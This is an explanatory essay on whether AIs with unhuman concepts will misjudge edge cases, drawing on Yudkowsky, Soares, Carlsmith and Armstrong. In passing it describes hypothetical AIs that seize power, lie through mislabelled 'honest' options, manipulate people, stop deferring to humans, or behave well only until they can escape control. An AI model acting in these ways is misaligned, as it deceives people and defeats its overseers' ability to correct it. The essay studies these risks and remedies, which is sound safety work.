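A machine whose concepts have unfamiliar components will probably judge some cases differently than people do. How much that matters depends on how often those cases come up and how much harm a wrong answer does. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict disaster from a powerful AI whose concepts and motives are unlike ours. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, thinks AIs may well be strange in this way, but that much of the strangeness could be harmless.

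### Why a powerful AI might seek out boundary cases

To optimise is to search for the option that scores highest by some standard. Yudkowsky's best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He doubts that engineers could build this AI even if they tried, although PAPERCLIP seems an easy concept to share. Carlsmith explains in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that Yudkowsky expects the search to end at objects that the AI counts as paperclips but we don't, perhaps because they take fewer resources to make. Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't help to tell the AI to ask us first and proceed only if we say yes, because it would then find boundary cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes".

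*Edge instantiation* is the general problem that the highest-scoring example of something may be very unnatural, or not an example at all. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a case in which Yudkowsky imagines a network that learns from a million pictures labelled "happiness" or "not happiness". If none of them shows a tiny smiley face made of molecules, we can't assume the network will classify one correctly. Many people find it hard to believe that an AI could be clever enough to be unstoppable and still mistake smiley faces for human happiness. The usual reply is that the AI might know exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else.

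Current AIs behave strangely mostly in extreme cases. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, that this is little reassurance about a superintelligent AI, which would have so many new options that practically every choice would be extreme. They compare this to food. Nearly everything that people in rich countries can eat today would have been extreme for their distant ancestors, and nobody could easily have predicted ice cream from what those ancestors ate.

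Search can certainly find rare mistakes, as it did when another program looked for weaknesses in KataGo.

### A worked example

Suppose a person and a machine agree 99.9% of the time about whether an option is honest. If the machine picks one option at random, there is a 0.1% chance that they disagree about it. If it considers 1,000 independent options, the chance that they agree about all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that they disagree about at least one.

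| Options considered | Chance that at least one is disputed | Chance of choosing a disputed option if these score no better than others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column never changes because a search that doesn't favour disputed options is no more likely than a random choice to end at one. If disputed options always score highest, the machine will choose one whenever one is available, and the middle column gives its chance of doing so. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if disputed options score unusually well.

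Suppose a machine has to make as much money as it can without lying, and the best honest plan earns 100 while a good lie earns 150. If the machine wrongly classifies one good lie as honest, it will choose that lie over every honest plan. Wrongly classifying an honest plan as a lie does less damage, because the machine only loses an option. If the machine and people disagree about one option in 1,000 on average, and half of those disagreements are of this second kind, the chance that 1,000 options include a dangerous one is 39%.

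The example also assumes that the options are independent, although real options often resemble each other. If the 1,000 options are really ten plans with 100 trivial variations each, the chance of a dispute is only about 1%. But the machine and the person may agree less about unusual options than about the familiar ones used to measure their agreement. If agreement fell to 99%, 1,000 independent options would almost certainly include a disputed one. The example also counts disagreements without measuring how serious they are.

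### Honesty and schmonesty

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith grants that an AI which optimised the whole future extremely hard for slightly wrong values would probably create a world people found worthless. But he doesn't think anyone should build such an AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, and he thinks these can tolerate more error because their concepts need to withstand only the optimisation each AI actually applies to them.

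He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The first is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power. The second would lie in some situations where the first wouldn't, but perhaps not in any that matter. Similarly, two people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about honesty in bizarre hypothetical cases but agree about nearly everything in daily life. If we trust Sally to be honest in some unusual situation, their disagreement is a reason to be less sure of Bob, but not to expect him to lie.

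How much disagreement is acceptable also depends on what the AI does with the concept. Recognising an unfamiliar picture of a cat seems to require less precision than producing the most cat-like picture possible, because only the second task involves searching for extremes. When Carlsmith asked an image generator for a maximally cat-like picture, the results were quite reasonable, though he thinks a direct search for whatever a network scores highest would be a better test. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing to say. Carlsmith hopes that AIs will use honesty as a filter in the same way. Even an AI that did look for the "schmonest" action would not necessarily have a reason to take over the world.

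Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with an ambitious goal will look for the best plan the filter allows, and may find one that is harmful without being a lie. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. It would also affect an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty, so human-like concepts are not a complete solution. But it makes schmonesty more dangerous, because the AI's search may find a lie that counts as schmonest.

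Yudkowsky doesn't expect a near miss like schmonesty. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says an AI's goals will more likely look roughly right in training, but the options that best satisfy them outside training will be nothing like what its developers hoped for. Carlsmith answers that imperfect generalisation isn't always catastrophic. For example, image classifiers misclassify some pictures that people recognise easily, but they usually recognise cats they haven't seen before. Carlsmith has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that an AI with a slightly wrong concept of obedience would seize power.

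He also doubts that the move from training to use has to be as large as Yudkowsky and Soares assume. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no chance to do serious harm, test it thoroughly, and then keep its abilities fixed when they give it more freedom. They could also keep training it on the work it does. One reader objected that this treats an AI as a set of habits when it may be pursuing a goal. An AI that wanted only its reward would behave well as long as it couldn't escape control, so we would learn little from its good behaviour until then.

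Carlsmith's reply is convincing against anyone who predicts disaster merely because AIs differ from humans. It doesn't show that the differences will be harmless, and he doesn't claim that it does. He thinks an AI that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than an image classifier, and he calls depending on powerful AIs with alien motives extremely scary.

### Which edge cases matter

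Carlsmith thinks many edge cases matter little, because whatever makes a case unclear often makes it less important too. Someone who values life may wonder whether a pattern that copies itself inside a computer is alive. There may be no answer, and even if the pattern counts as alive, it may lack most of what makes life valuable in ordinary cases. People also get conceptual questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest. These mistakes can do harm, but few are irreversible. The worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone, are not edge cases, so it doesn't take subtle judgment to see that they are wrong.

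Carlsmith's main exception is manipulation. Brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but nobody has a good account of when an emotional appeal is manipulative. A very capable AI could predict how people would respond to almost anything it said, far better than a parent can with a child or an advertiser with a customer, so it would constantly face new questions about manipulation without having to search for them. Carlsmith thinks that if AIs systematically manipulated people, the result could be as bad as any other permanent catastrophe.

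The AI often couldn't settle such a question by asking a person. The situation might be too complicated for a person to understand, or there might be no time. Or the AI might foresee that the answer would be yes or no depending on how it phrased the question, so it would have to decide what counts as manipulation before asking.

Carlsmith has similar concerns about honesty, and about decisions that people can't evaluate and may not be able to reverse, such as how to govern the settlement of space. He thinks that in these cases both an AI's starting concepts and its way of extending them need to be considerably more human-like, because the answer depends on finer details of our concepts.

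This is the strongest argument for human-like concepts in the dispute, because it doesn't depend on the AI searching for extremes. But Carlsmith asks for human-like judgment, and a machine with other components might provide that, particularly if it had learned a great deal about how people extend their concepts. This would be hard to confirm, since people can't check the answers in these cases.

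### Whose judgment should the machine match?

People also disagree with each other about unusual cases, as they do about finches, so a requirement to "match humans" must specify which humans and how closely. Carlsmith compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the older question of whose values an AI should have, and doesn't try to answer either.

Whether a machine's disagreement is acceptable can depend on the standard used. Suppose that people judge 100 difficult cases of possible dishonesty, and that the average person agrees with the majority on 80 of them. A machine that also agrees on 80 matches the majority as often as the average person does, but its other 20 verdicts might all be ones that no person would give. A stricter standard would accept only verdicts that a reasonable number of people share. This would rule out inhuman mistakes, but it would still allow the machine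 to side with a different minority each time, which no single person would do.

An AI's judgments could also be compared either with what people think now or with what they would think after reflection. Stuart Armstrong, in his interview with Filan, gives the example of "all men are created equal". The people who wrote this did not intend it to give women the vote, but he thinks women's suffrage follows fairly directly from it and considers this a successful extension of the concept. A machine that matched the writers' own judgments would have rejected that extension. Carlsmith prefers to use what people would endorse on reflection, which seems right for moral concepts but is much harder to test than agreement with a survey.

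### Asking people

The simplest remedy is for a system to consult someone when it is unclear how a concept applies, but this only works if the system recognises that the case is unclear. The classifier that confidently mistook an altered panda for a gibbon would not have asked. Training can help, since the AligNet students became less certain about comparisons that people found difficult, but those were comparisons between ordinary photographs. An AI that cares about schmonesty may also fail to ask, because a case on the boundary of honesty may be a clear case of schmonesty.

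The system also has to keep deferring to people after they answer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* caricatures the danger with an AI that gets its answer, kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips. Carlsmith has a similar worry about AIs that defer only because they are unsure what people want. Such an AI might scan someone's brain to find out, and would then have no reason to defer.

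### Generating several extensions

Armstrong regards asking a human as a stopgap. In concept extrapolation, the system itself works out how a concept might extend to new circumstances. His simplest example is an AI that learns from pictures in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every face that isn't smiling has "sad". The AI can't tell whether its training labels refer to the expression or the word, but the difference doesn't matter until a smiling face appears with "sad" written on it. The AI should then detect that the two features no longer go together and produce a candidate rule for each.

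A system that considers only one rule may never discover its mistake. Armstrong mentions agents that learned to play a simple video game in which the coin they were supposed to reach was always at the far right. They learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else.

A system can learn from new data which features to separate. Armstrong describes training pictures in which one digit appears above another, and both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could classify the pictures by any of hundreds of smaller ones, such as the upper left curve of the top zero. If the system later sees many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it should learn to treat top and bottom separately. If the new pictures mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it should separate left from right. So a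 system may be able to find a useful division without starting from human components, but only if it has seen data in which the features vary independently and can represent the difference. If it had combined the face and the word into a single feature, it might not detect the conflict between them.

Once the system has several candidate interpretations, it can compromise between them. Suppose it doesn't know whether its designers want happy people or videos of happy people. One plan yields 1 unit of happiness and 100 of video, and another yields 40 of each. Adding the units favours the first plan, by 101 to 80. Armstrong suggests adding their logarithms instead, which makes each extra unit count for less. The first plan then scores ln 1 + ln 100, or 4.6, and the second scores 2 × ln 40, or 7.4, so the system chooses the plan that does reasonably well on both interpretations.

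Filan objected that two candidates may want opposite things, which leaves nothing to compromise on. Armstrong agreed that the method doesn't really work then, and called it a placeholder. He hopes to exclude most such candidates because human values rarely reverse for no reason, but that relies on knowledge of human values. He also thinks getting the right extension among the candidates is harder than choosing it. Unfamiliar components could do the most harm when the candidates are generated, since a system can't choose an extension that isn't among them.

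### Limiting the search

Developers could instead limit how hard a system optimises. In the worked example, a machine that considers 10 options has a 1% chance of meeting a disputed one, compared with 63% for a machine that considers 1,000. This is the only one of the three remedies that doesn't require the system to recognise an edge case, because it makes edge cases rarer. However, the system will also miss some good plans.

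*Edge instantiation* points out that a system told to stop at "good enough" can still go to extremes to make sure it has met a modest goal. An AI whose goal is only ten paperclips might keep building machines to count them, since each count makes it slightly more certain that there are ten. Absolute rules have a similar problem. An AI that puts never lying above everything else may focus obsessively on reducing the chance that anything it says counts as a lie. Carlsmith therefore prefers rules with a large but limited weight, although a weight that is too small would let the AI decide that some lies are worth telling.

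Limiting the search does little to address manipulation, because an AI that talks to people will face questions about it however few options it considers. Carlsmith suggests starting with AIs that reliably avoid obvious harms, giving them work that doesn't require very human-like concepts, and using their help to build AIs that can handle the subtler cases. He admits that researchers may have to deal with manipulation sooner, because even the earlier AIs would probably be able to manipulate the researchers working with them.
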